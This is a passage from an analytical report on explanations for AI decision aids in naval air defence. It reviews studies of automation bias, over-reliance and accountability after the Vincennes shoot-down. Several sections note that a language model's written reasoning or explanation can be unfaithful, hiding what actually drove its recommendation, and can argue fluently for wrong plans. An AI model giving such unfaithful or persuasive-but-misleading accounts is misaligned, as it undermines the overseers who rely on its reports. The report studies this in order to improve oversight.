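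Some language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. Developers now generally consider this text useful for spotting problems but not a complete record of what produced the answer. A navy should still save it for investigators, and may need to negotiate for access to the full text because some suppliers show customers only a summary.

### Checking the plan instead

A navy can also have the model cite its sources, or it can check the model's claims against track data, run the plan in a simulator or have a second system verify it. These methods check the plan or the facts behind it, but they do not explain the model. That may be enough for many decisions, because a commander needs a good plan more than an account of how the software found it.

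Citations let a planner open the report behind "submarine seen in the north on Tuesday" and check that it exists and matches the claim, which is a good defence against hallucinations. But a citation does not show that the model used the report, because the model could have chosen the southern route first and found the report afterwards. The report also supports only the sighting, so the planner still has to judge whether the sighting is a good reason to go south.

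An ordinary program can compare a language model's claims about position, speed and height with the ship's track data. On USS Vincennes, such a check would have contradicted the reports that the airliner was descending. The program can't test a claim about a pilot's intent, and it would pass a claim based on a faulty IFF reading if the track data contained the same fault. It also needs the model's sentences converted into claims it can look up, and using another language model for this may introduce errors.

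A simulator tests a plan's consequences, which is especially useful when the plan comes from a language model. In German simulations of fights between uncrewed fleets, tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents, according to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026). The article's headline refers to 5,000 runs. More runs reduce chance error. If a plan succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Over 5,000 runs with the same success rate, it is about one.

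More runs do not help if the simulated enemy behaves unrealistically. Two common causes, according to *Are You REDy?*, an article about the German military's GhostPlay simulation project, are simulated enemies that do not adapt and designers' biased assumptions about how an enemy behaves. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, and warns more broadly against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics. A simulator's success rate is one such metric, and it leaves out anything the designers did not model, such as an exhausted crew.

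A language model can also play the enemy. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia in an Arctic crisis against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. NSI found that the model behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on them, but was weak at modelling leaders' psychology, strategic culture and volatile decisions. Newer models may do better. A staff that tested its plan only against such an opponent could prepare for an enemy more orderly than the real one.

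The prompt listed strategic priorities, institutional influences and escalation risk as factors for the model to weigh before each move. Any reasons it gave would probably have concerned those factors, regardless of what had produced the move.

A second system helps most when it works differently from the first. A program that checks fuel, distances and ammunition can reject an impossible plan, much as the Canadian engageability check rejects an impossible shot, but it cannot judge whether a possible plan is wise. A second language model could comment on that, but it may miss the same flaws as the first. If each model misses 10% of bad plans, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same plans. Staff could give the second model the plan without the first model's rationale, so that a persuasive argument does not sway it.

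Staff can test what influenced a recommendation by changing one input and running the model again, as with track 2206's IFF reply. Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, they could ask for the plan 20 times with the remark about the admiral's preference and 20 times without it. If the model recommended the southern route in 18 runs with the remark and 7 without it, the remark influenced the recommendation, even if no rationale mentioned it. Staff ashore usually have time for this test, but it can only reveal influences that somebody thinks to remove.

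## Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can be faithful, short and easy to read and still leave an officer's decision unchanged, or make it worse. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving people the same advice with and without them and counting the mistakes. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because otherwise anyone who accepts all of it will do well. In the experiments closest to naval work, explanations generally helped people accept good advice. It is much less clear whether they help people reject bad advice, and the most realistic experiment did not measure this.

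### The TADMUS experiment

The US Navy's TADMUS programme on decisions under stress followed the Vincennes shooting. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the decision aid that came out of it and a test with experienced crews. (They date the shoot-down to 1986, two years too early.)

The designers started from how officers already work. An earlier analysis of combat information center (CIC) crews had found that 87% of their exchanges about the situation involved matching what they saw to something familiar, and only 12% involved building a story to explain facts that did not fit. In tests on existing equipment, experienced crews mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and held on to their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later. The Vincennes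 crew had made at least the last two of these mistakes.

These decisions are difficult partly because the same data can fit several interpretations. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) gives altitude as an example. Officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. A pilot who ignores radio warnings may be attacking or harassing the ship, or may have no radio that can receive them. Two or three such facts are rarely enough to determine whether an aircraft is a threat.

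Most of the aid redrew data that the ship already had. One display showed a track's height and distance from the ship over time, so that nobody had to remember whether it was climbing. Another set out the planned responses on a timeline. The display that came closest to an explanation was "Basis for Assessment". The officer chose an assessment of the track, such as "threat" or "non-threat", and the display listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it, what was unknown and what the officer would have to assume. For track 2206, the unidentified aircraft near an airlane, it might have looked like this:

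| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Heading for the ship, no IFF reply | Close to an airlane, 250 knots |
| Evidence against | Close to an airlane, 250 knots | Heading for the ship, no IFF reply |
| Unknown | What it is carrying | Where it took off |
| Assumption | It has a weapon | Its transponder is broken, off or on the wrong setting |

The officer can check the assumptions. If calling the track a threat means assuming that it has a weapon, the officer can ask a nearby friendly aircraft to fly over and look.

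Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the aid, whose main users were the commanding officer and the TAO. They worked in a simulator that a preliminary report by Hutchins and Kowalski describes as a six-station copy of an Aegis cruiser's CIC. Each team went through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the aid added, and the researchers varied the order. In the scenarios, many targets appeared in a short time, and a good number of them were ambiguous.

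At set points in each scenario, the researchers asked teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the aid named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through. The difference was small late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat.

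The aid did not change how often teams warned an aircraft or illuminated it with radar, which a pilot may take as a step towards an attack. Several experts doubted that these counts measured skill, because a commander with a clear picture might rightly hold back. Teams also passed less sensor data by voice when they had the aid, which matters in a CIC because crowded voice circuits were one reason nobody corrected the mistake on Vincennes.

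These results are good for the aid as a whole, but they are little evidence of whether the reasons helped. The researchers lacked the resources to test each display separately, so the display of a track's height over time may have produced most of the benefit. Observers checked once a minute and found officers attending to the aid 66% of the time, mostly to its upper half, which did not include Basis for Assessment. Officers rated that display as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also thought it would help them avoid firing at friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues report no count of mistaken engagements.

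The tested aid also included a kind of explanation, which used coloured squares to show how well a track matched a template for known threats, much as Liebhaber and Feher's program does. Officers did not like this feature or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it.

Morrison and colleagues do not report how often the aid's threat assessments were wrong, or whether the crews noticed. Officers asked for a way to override those assessments, which suggests they sometimes disagreed with them. In their summary, Morrison and colleagues also credit the aid with greater confidence and lower workload, but their results include no measurement of either.

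### Wrong advice with sound reasons

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) measured what people do with wrong advice. The 27 participants were civilian staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group with little or no experience of identifying ships. They labelled vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect. An "intelligent agent" recommended a label based on data from an uncrewed aircraft's camera, radar and electronic sensors. Participants could also see the ship's own radar and the identification data that vessels broadcast.

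Everyone used three versions of the display, in varying order. The first used colours to mark the vessel's appearance, speed and course, and electronic emissions as threatening, harmless or unknown. The second added a written reason for each mark, and the third also added a forecast. In each session the agent assessed 14 vessels correctly and six incorrectly.

| | Colours only | With reasons | With reasons and forecasts |
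|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice and chose the right label | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Time to accept correct advice | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Time to reject wrong advice correctly | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

Reasons clearly made people more willing to accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. The 27 participants faced a total of 162 wrong recommendations with each display. The percentages correspond to 23 wrong recommendations accepted with colours only, 35 with reasons, and 25 with reasons and forecasts. The differences between the displays were not statistically significant, so the rise to 35 could be chance.

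Overall accuracy still rose from about 84% to 88% and then 93%. All of that gain came from correct advice, so the gain would shrink if the aid were wrong more often, for example because an enemy was deceiving it.

Chan concludes that the fuller display made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. This conclusion rests on sensitivity, a measure that compares how often people accept each kind. Sensitivity rises if people accept more of the correct advice, even if they catch no more of the mistakes, which is roughly what happened. On a separate measure, reasons made participants more inclined to accept whatever the agent recommended.

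The agent always analysed the aircraft's data correctly, but it was wrong about six vessels because it lacked information from the ship's own radar or the broadcast data. Participants could not have found these mistakes by reading the agent's reasons more closely. They had to look at another part of the screen. Gettysburg's crew would likewise have had to look beyond the radar, to the carrier's flight schedule.

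People took about seven seconds longer to reject bad advice when it came with reasons. Chan suggests that they may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule a recommendation that has been explained. A crew defending against a fast sea-skimming missile cannot spare seven seconds, but a crew watching an unidentified aircraft several minutes away could.

The experiment has limits. Participants had a booklet and a decision tree beside them, and they were told to be quick but faced no consequence for being slow. Nobody did the task without the agent, so the experiment did not test whether its advice helped. With only six wrong recommendations per session, it could also have missed a moderate effect on how people handle them.

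### Pilots and controllers of uncrewed vehicles

Other studies found that reasons helped with wrong advice too. Chan reviews several of them.

Helldin (2014) had fighter pilots classify targets using three displays. The first showed text about the object, the second added the software's suggested class, and the third also showed the sensor values behind the suggestion, with past values for comparison. The pilots classified most accurately with the third display and trusted it most, but they reported a slightly higher workload. They took longer than with text alone whenever the software suggested a class, even without reasons, presumably because they then had a second opinion to consider. They expected to get faster with training.

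Chan notes that the third display contained much more information than the others. Its success may therefore have come from the extra sensor data and not from users knowing how the software had used them. A navy might get the same benefit by showing the data without any recommendation.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people plan routes for several uncrewed vehicles with advice from software. When the software gave more of its reasoning, participants became better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, without needing more time or effort. Chan's participants improved only at accepting good advice. The results may differ because the tasks did. Mercado's participants could compare a recommended route with the map and the purpose of the mission, whereas Chan's had to notice that the agent lacked a fact.

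Information about uncertainty seems to make people more careful, which isn't always safe. In a study by Riveiro and colleagues (2014), operators who were shown the data's uncertainty made fewer attempts at a final identification and didn't need more time. But they were more likely to label a target as suspect, perhaps because they were thinking of the worst case. Near a busy airlane, this could endanger airliners. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that users relied on a combat identification system more appropriately and performed better when they knew how reliable it was.

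The National Academies committee advised against long explanations under heavy workload, but Rovira and colleagues (2014) found that showing the context behind the software's advice improved performance on a surveillance task only when the task was demanding. Both could be right if the context was brief and saved people from looking it up. An explanation that replaces a search may be most useful when a crew is busy, provided it doesn't add much reading.

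### Explaining the advice or showing the situation

Extra data might serve the same purpose as an explanation. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared the two directly in a study of 180 people recruited online. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe along a proposed path. They made a first decision after studying six charts of the flight, then decided again after seeing the verdict of an "AI Mission Computer".

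The researchers scripted the computer's verdicts so that it was right in 60% of the missions and always failed in particular weather. One group of participants saw only the verdict. A second group saw it after looking at what the researchers call context: the weather, the probe's expected entry angle and the state of its satellite navigation. A third group read a one-sentence explanation with the verdict, and a fourth had both the context and the explanation.

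With neither context nor an explanation, participants made the right final decision about 70% of the time. With context, an explanation, or both, they were right about 80% of the time, with no significant differences among these three groups. Always following the computer would have been right 60% of the time, so the participants' own judgment improved accuracy. They still agreed with about 40% of the computer's wrong verdicts.

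People who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the computer slightly more often than people who had seen the context. Srivastava and Feigh take this as a sign that context encourages over-reliance on the software less than explanations do. That would be useful in a CIC, where context such as "two of our aircraft have not landed" or a warning that the ship's IFF is failing can be given without explaining a neural network.

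But the evidence for that advantage is weak. The group with no help and the group with context came from earlier experiments, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the displays. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the effect on whether people changed their minds, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.02. Participants also had no time limit, whereas an air-defence crew may not have time to study several screens of context before each decision.

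A small experiment in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) suggests where reasons are most needed. Seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years at sea, used a full bridge simulator to play the role of supervisors ashore, overseeing eight ships. When a ship needed help, they had at least 60 seconds before it had to turn. An electronic chart showed a suggested route but gave no reason for it. An experienced navigator had drawn the routes, and in four of the eight scenarios they were safe but not the best choice.

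The students could usually work out the reason for the route from the traffic and the collision regulations when one other ship was nearby. Five of the seven found it much harder when the route took account of more than one ship. In one scenario the route passed behind the first ship and then turned left to keep clear of the second, but students thought it was meant to cross ahead of both. All seven wanted to be able to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would end. Four also wanted the display to name the regulation it was applying.

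The students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 out of 100 on average, and their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at 44. Two students recalled no misleading suggestions, although half the routes were poor. Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students followed the poor routes, and the system gave no group written reasons for its suggestions. The study is better evidence of what young navigators would like to see than of whether seeing it would help them.

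### Automation bias and persuasive reasons

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person may miss something because the machine did not point it out, which is an error of omission. A crew would make this error if it ignored track 2206 because the software rated it low, and was then attacked by it. A person may also follow the machine despite contradictory information, which is an error of commission. The crew would make this error if it fired because the software rated the track high, even though the height and speed on the console pointed to an airliner.

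In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had gauges and an aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those with only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed some of its instructions that the gauges showed to be wrong.

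Even diligent officers may accept an aid's advice without checking it. Suppose the aid is right 95 times out of 100 and each check takes 20 seconds. An officer who checks every time will spend more than half an hour finding five mistakes, and has other work to do. Not checking is reasonable for most tracks but disastrous for a few.

A reason might seem to be the cure, since it gives the officer something to check. It can help only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and its reasons look sensible in 95% of the cases where it is right and in 90% of the cases where it is wrong. After reading a sensible reason, the officer should put the chance that the advice is right at

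(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.905.

That is barely higher than the 0.9 the officer started with, but an officer who has just read a good argument will probably feel much surer. If the reasons look sensible in only 30% of the cases where the advice is wrong, then seeing reasons that look sensible raises the chance that the advice is right to 0.97. Seeing reasons that don't look sensible lowers it to 0.39, which gives the officer good grounds to stop and look again.

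This may be why the experiments disagree. Chan's agent gave equally sound reasons for right and wrong advice because it always analysed its data correctly. When Srivastava and Feigh's computer was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict, so an attentive participant could spot the mistake. Whether explanations would help a navy may therefore depend on which of these its software resembles. A language model is closer to Chan's agent, because it can produce a fluent argument for almost any plan.

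Experiments outside the military have had similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

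Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. The experiments covered many kinds of task and explanation, so a good explanation could still work well in a CIC, but the result is a strong reason not to assume that it will.

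In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. By that standard, "missile A will enter the radar's blind zone" is a good reason, because an officer can check it by looking at the geometry. "IFF: +0.333" is a poor one, because checking it would mean recalculating the model's output.

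Making people think before they see the advice can work better than explaining it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, made people decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance more, but people liked them less. Srivastava and Feigh's participants also committed to an answer before seeing the computer's, which may have helped them resist it. A TAO could do the same when an aircraft is several minutes away, but with four seconds left there is time for only one decision.

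Time pressure can also change which kind of AI help is best. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles. Some forms of AI help became more useful than others when people had to hurry, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from others. A display that works well in an unhurried trial ashore may therefore be the wrong one for a ship under attack.

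Training also affects over-reliance, though perhaps not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not officers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a one-hour course makes a crew safer.

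### The experiment that would settle more

A realistic test would have serving crews use a learned model that is sometimes wrong, with no more time than they would have at sea. None of the four experiments described in most detail used a learned model, and only TADMUS used experienced naval crews.

| Experiment | People | Where the advice came from | Wrong advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Eight expert naval teams | Algorithms modelled on how officers reason | Not reported | Compressed scenarios |
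| Chan | 27 civilian defence staff | A simulator with planned errors | 30% | No limit, told to be quick |
| Srivastava and Feigh | 180 people online | A script | 40% | No limit |
| Madsen and colleagues | Seven deck-officer students | An experienced navigator | Half the routes poor but safe | At least 60 seconds before the turn |

The lack of learned models in these experiments matters because such models can fail in less predictable ways. Chan's agent was wrong whenever it lacked a particular kind of information, and the Mars computer was wrong in particular weather. A person could learn either pattern. A neural network may be wrong about two aircraft that have nothing obvious in common, and a post-hoc explanation of its output may also be unfaithful. None of these experiments gave people a false explanation of correct advice, or an explanation that hid what the model actually relied on,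 as in the example of track 2206's bearing.

The other three experiments did not test crews, which matters because advice in a CIC passes through several people. On Vincennes, operators' mistaken reports reached the captain as facts. An explanation on one console might help the operator who reads it, but the captain might still hear only "hostile". In TADMUS, the aid changed what people told each other, which a test of individuals at separate screens would miss.

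Such an experiment is hard to run partly because wrong advice has to be rare to be realistic. Suppose that eight teams each go through four scenarios, as in TADMUS, and that every scenario contains one wrong recommendation. Half of the 32 wrong recommendations come with reasons. If the teams accept six of the 16 without reasons and three of the 16 with them, they make half as many mistakes when given reasons, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 43% of the time. The researchers would need many more teams, or advice that is wrong far more often than any navy would tolerate, and teams that often see wrong advice soon stop trusting it.

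Further research may fill some of the gaps, for example when the Cognitive Shadow researchers add the software's advice to their test. *From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project listed by Tilburg University, involves developing explanations for military software that detects objects in combined infrared and colour images. It is due to end with an experiment on whether the explanations support well-founded trust or encourage over-reliance when the software's reliability changes.

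## Can someone answer for acting on unexplained advice?

A navy might want explanations even if they never prevented a mistake, because they could help it fairly hold someone responsible when one happened. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from data deprive people of the knowledge and control that make it fair to hold them responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) traces the debate about "responsibility gaps" back to him. Such a gap exists when a machine does harm but none of the people who built and used it deserves the blame.

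Applied to a decision aid, the argument goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if they could understand and control what they were doing.
2. An officer who follows an opaque model's advice cannot understand why the model gave it.
3. If the advice is wrong, the officer is therefore not responsible for the result.
4. The designers and buyers could not foresee that particular error, so they are not responsible either.

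Nobody is then responsible, and the usual remedy is to demand that the software explain itself.

### Testing the argument on one engagement

Suppose a TAO fires at track 2206, the unidentified aircraft near an airlane, because a neural network rated it "hostile, 0.8". The aircraft turns out to be an airliner.

The TAO had control in the sense that he could have held fire. Whether he had enough understanding is harder to say. He knew he was firing at an aircraft but not that it was an airliner. Ignorance usually excuses people only if they could not reasonably have avoided it. If he had three minutes and never looked at the height and speed on his console, he is to blame for not looking. If he knew that nobody had tested the network near this coast, he knew he was risking other people's lives. He can be blamed in either case without understanding the network, so the first premise is too strong.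 It should require only that he could have understood the risk he was taking.

The second premise matters most when the officer and the network disagree. Suppose the TAO thinks the track is an airliner that has strayed off course. The network may have picked up a radar emission that he missed, or it may be reacting to the aircraft's bearing. Without a reason he can't tell which, so either choice is partly a guess. An explanation would help him if it were faithful.

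The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can foresee a rate of error without foreseeing each error. Suppose tests show that the network rates one airliner in 1,000 as hostile, and 200 airliners pass the ship every day. It will then rate about six a month as hostile. Whoever approved the network could have worked this out, and was relying on the TAO to catch all six. That person should answer for accepting the rate and for whether the TAO had the time and information to catch the mistakes. A gap in responsibility remains only for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed.

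Military practice also doesn't depend on the first premise. A captain answers for a ship that somebody else is steering. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that armed forces assign responsibility through command, legally and institutionally, and that theories centred on direct control of a machine fit this practice badly. The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain even though his watch team did not know the ship's IFF was failing. Someone can therefore be accountable even when it is unclear how much blame he deserves.

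Lima and colleagues cite a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for military robots in advance. This would guarantee that someone could be punished after an inquiry. The arrangement would be fair only if that person had the power to refuse the system.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explainability matters less to the people who use military AI than the ICRC and the US Defense Department suppose. He gives several reasons:

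- Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals needs a user who can predict when it will work, and that user does not have to be able to explain it.
- Much military AI is simple enough to read already. Some opaque AI does jobs in which a wrong target is unlikely, such as close combat between fighter jets.
- If nobody supervises a weapon during its mission, nobody is there to read an explanation. A list drawn up beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use or would leave things out.
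- If somebody does supervise it, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, while a full one may take too long to read and require training in computer science.
- Explanations may convince a force that anyone with general training can operate any system. They could become a "check box" that makes a system look fit for use when nobody aboard knows it well.

Wood sees explanations as very valuable to the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults, but he argues that they can mislead everyone else. He borrows an example from Rudin, in which two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

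Most of the article is about autonomous weapons, so the first three reasons have little bearing on a neural network that advises a TAO. The last two do apply, although lack of time matters less when an aircraft is several minutes away. Wood also assumes that designers will choose cautious settings, which miss some real targets to avoid hitting the wrong ones. A warship's designers are under pressure to do the opposite, because one missed missile could sink the ship.

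Wood wants AI systems to have "handlers" who train with one system until they know its habits, rather than users who read explanations. His model is the military dog handler, who can't read the dog's mind but, if good at the job, knows when it will behave and when it may not. Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible for mistakes. He says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and would predict Buddy's behavior better than an animal psychologist who had never met the dog. If Wood is right, a person can be responsible for acting with a partner whose reasons are hidden.

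The comparison is less convincing aboard a ship. Buddy's owner finds out within a minute whether there was food in the bushes. A tactical action officer may never learn whether an aircraft that flew past was hostile, so he gets practice with that kind of feedback mainly in simulators and replays. An update at sea can also leave the crew with a network it has never worked with, whereas Buddy's owner has the same dog every day.

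Wood uses the Vincennes case to support his view. He blames poor cooperation between people, machines and units, and the Navy's investigation largely supports this. He also quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in the system's abilities, but that description fits the evidence poorly, because crew members believed one another over Aegis's correct altitude readings.

### His critics and his later view

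Published disagreement with Wood is mostly indirect. Lindelauf and Meerveld took the opposite view in *Building trust in military AI starts with opening the black box* (2025). *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists their article among works that promote explainable AI for the military. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, reports that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are already testing commitments that commanders will understand their systems, partly because of the use of off-the-shelf technology and partly because there are no clear guidelines on how much understanding is enough. This supports Wood's doubts that armed forces can meet such commitments, but it counts against his alternative, since a crew that has just received an off-the-shelf product has had no time to become its handler.

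Wood's later position is stricter than his 2024 article might suggest. He and Rebera argue that, by default, commanders should not deploy opaque systems. They should use one only when working without it would exhaust their capacity for sound judgement, and only after considering simpler software and human subordinates. A commander who doesn't know what mistakes the system might make should not use it at all. Wood and Rebera still put judgement ahead of explanation, but they accept that explainability can be useful outside the design laboratory, by helping commanders decide what limits to place on a system.

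Wood and Rebera's rule would be hard to follow at sea. They describe judgement as a meter running from 100 to 0 and conclude that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day very near zero, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. A captain who managed this perfectly would have almost nothing left for an unexpected attack that evening. Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are. And if the classifier is built into the combat system, the TAO may have no say in whether the ship uses it. But Wood and Rebera also expect superiors to take such decisions away from subordinates who are unfit to make them, which is more practical because it doesn't rely on exhausted officers to assess their own fitness.

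### Can a good record replace a reason?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still dispute how lithium treats bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used examples like these in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that proven accuracy can matter more than explanation. By the same reasoning, a TAO could justifiably rely on a network that had made fewer mistakes than experienced officers over thousands of tracks. He already relies on radar processing he probably couldn't explain.

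But medical evidence usually stays valid for longer. Most illnesses don't change in response to a drug trial, and if they do, as when bacteria become resistant, doctors stop trusting the old results. An enemy can study how a ship reacts and change tactics within days. A navy also measures much of a network's reliability in peacetime exercises, with its own pilots playing the attackers.

An average can also mislead an officer about the case in front of him. Suppose the network is right about 95% of tracks and the TAO about 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The network is right and the TAO wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. When they disagree, the chance that the network is right is therefore

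9.5 / (9.5 + 4.5) = 68%.

The TAO should still give the network's view more weight than his own, but 68% is a much poorer basis for firing a missile than 95%. A navy could measure this figure by recording disagreements in exercises, but the TAO still could not tell from it whether the network is right about this aircraft. With a faithful reason he might be able to, provided that the reasons tend to look worse when the advice is wrong.

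An inquiry would need more than the average success rate too. It couldn't tell from a 95% rate whether the officer was careful but unlucky or recklessly ignored a sensor warning, or whether the supplier knew about the fault that caused the error.

Drug safety also depends on more than averages. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, the label warns which patients should avoid it, and doctors watch for side effects. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes a similar approach for military machines, in which commanders would delegate control only within certified limits on behaviour and performance. A navy might certify a classifier for the open ocean but not for a strait beside an airport. The officer would then need to know whether the ship was inside the limits, which is easier than understanding the network. This is the best version of the argument from reliability, but new enemy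 tactics could make the certificate outdated without anyone aboard noticing.

Outsiders also have less chance to check the evidence, because navies keep much of their testing secret, whereas researchers often publish drug trials. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* calls this a "double black box", because military secrecy surrounds a model that is already opaque. A good record can justify a crew's reliance on software if they have seen it. That record gives very little assurance to an airliner's passengers, who haven't seen it and, unlike most patients, haven't agreed to take the risk.

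### How an explanation can shift the blame

Explanations could also lead people to assign responsibility less fairly. Lima and colleagues argue that people may blame software more if it appears to have reasons, because they start to see it as an agent that makes choices. People may also blame whoever received the explanation, wrongly assuming that it gave them control. Designers can encourage both mistakes to draw attention away from their own decisions.

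The paper is about civilian systems, such as those used in hiring and medicine. It draws on psychological studies of blame but includes no experiment comparing blame with and without explanations. In the passage most relevant to a TAO, Lima and colleagues note briefly that users may absorb the designers' responsibility because users are closest to the harm. They leave that problem to future research.

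This could happen on a ship. Suppose the TAO has four seconds to read "hostile: low, no IFF, one radar only" before he must decide whether to fire. He fires, and the aircraft turns out to be friendly. At the inquiry, the supplier points out that the screen displayed a warning about the single radar. The explanation was short and accurate, but investigators now focus on an officer who disregarded a warning. Without the explanation, they might have spent more time on why the navy had bought a classifier that would label an aircraft hostile on such thin evidence.

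The explanation could also protect him. If the screen had wrongly shown that the aircraft's radar emissions matched a known missile, he could show that he had acted reasonably on that information. An inquiry should therefore establish how long the explanation was on the screen and what else he was doing at the time. He should answer for failing to heed a warning only if he had time to read it and could still have acted on it.

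Officers may also change their behaviour in anticipation of an inquiry. If a TAO overrules a correct warning and a missile hits the ship, the record will show that he was warned. If he follows a wrong warning, he can put part of the blame on the software. Following the advice may therefore be safer for his career even when his own judgement is better, and a persuasive explanation on the record would increase the pressure to follow it.

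### Reasons, records and someone to answer to

Lima and colleagues use a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A person is accountable to a forum, such as a court or board of inquiry, if they must explain and justify their conduct to it, and the forum can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. Under this definition, an officer must explain their own conduct. "The network rated it hostile, the height and speed agreed, and I had 20 seconds" could be a good answer even if nobody can say how the network reached its rating.

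To give that answer, the officer needs to have had grounds for trusting the advice when he fired. These could include a faithful explanation, test results, known limits or a second sensor. The forum needs traceability. Engineers who rerun the model months later might discover that it depended on the bearing, even though no explanation available that night would have revealed this. Their discovery could show that the supplier or the buyer was at fault, but it could not give the officer grounds he lacked at the time.

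Good records are of little use if no forum will hear the case. After Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defects in its design. In *Koohi v. United States*, Reinhardt (1992) wrote the appeal court's opinion upholding the dismissal of both claims. Federal law bars claims arising from combat in time of war, and he held that this bar applied whether the military had acted "carefully or negligently". He also held that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to the people against whom the ship directed force. A second judge, Kleinfeld, noted that the United States had paid money to the passengers' estates without acknowledging wrongdoing.

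An explanation on the captain's screen would not have changed the court's ruling. It concerned claims for money, so it did not prevent the Navy from disciplining its officers or a military court from trying them. But it left the relatives unable to question the manufacturers in court about the design.

*Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* reports that American courts disagree significantly about how widely the combat exception applies. It also describes an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which can protect a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. If a navy approves a specification that doesn't ask for explanations, it may find it hard to blame the supplier for leaving them out. The warning requirement also gives suppliers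 a legal reason to disclose a model's known failures.

### Dividing the responsibility

Lima and colleagues want organisations to keep records of their decisions from the time they commission a system through to any later investigation, and to ask at the outset whether the system needs to explain itself at all. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) similarly argues for building human agency into every stage, from before development to the review after use. On a warship, the duties might fall like this:

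| Who | What they could owe | What they would answer for |
|---|---|---|
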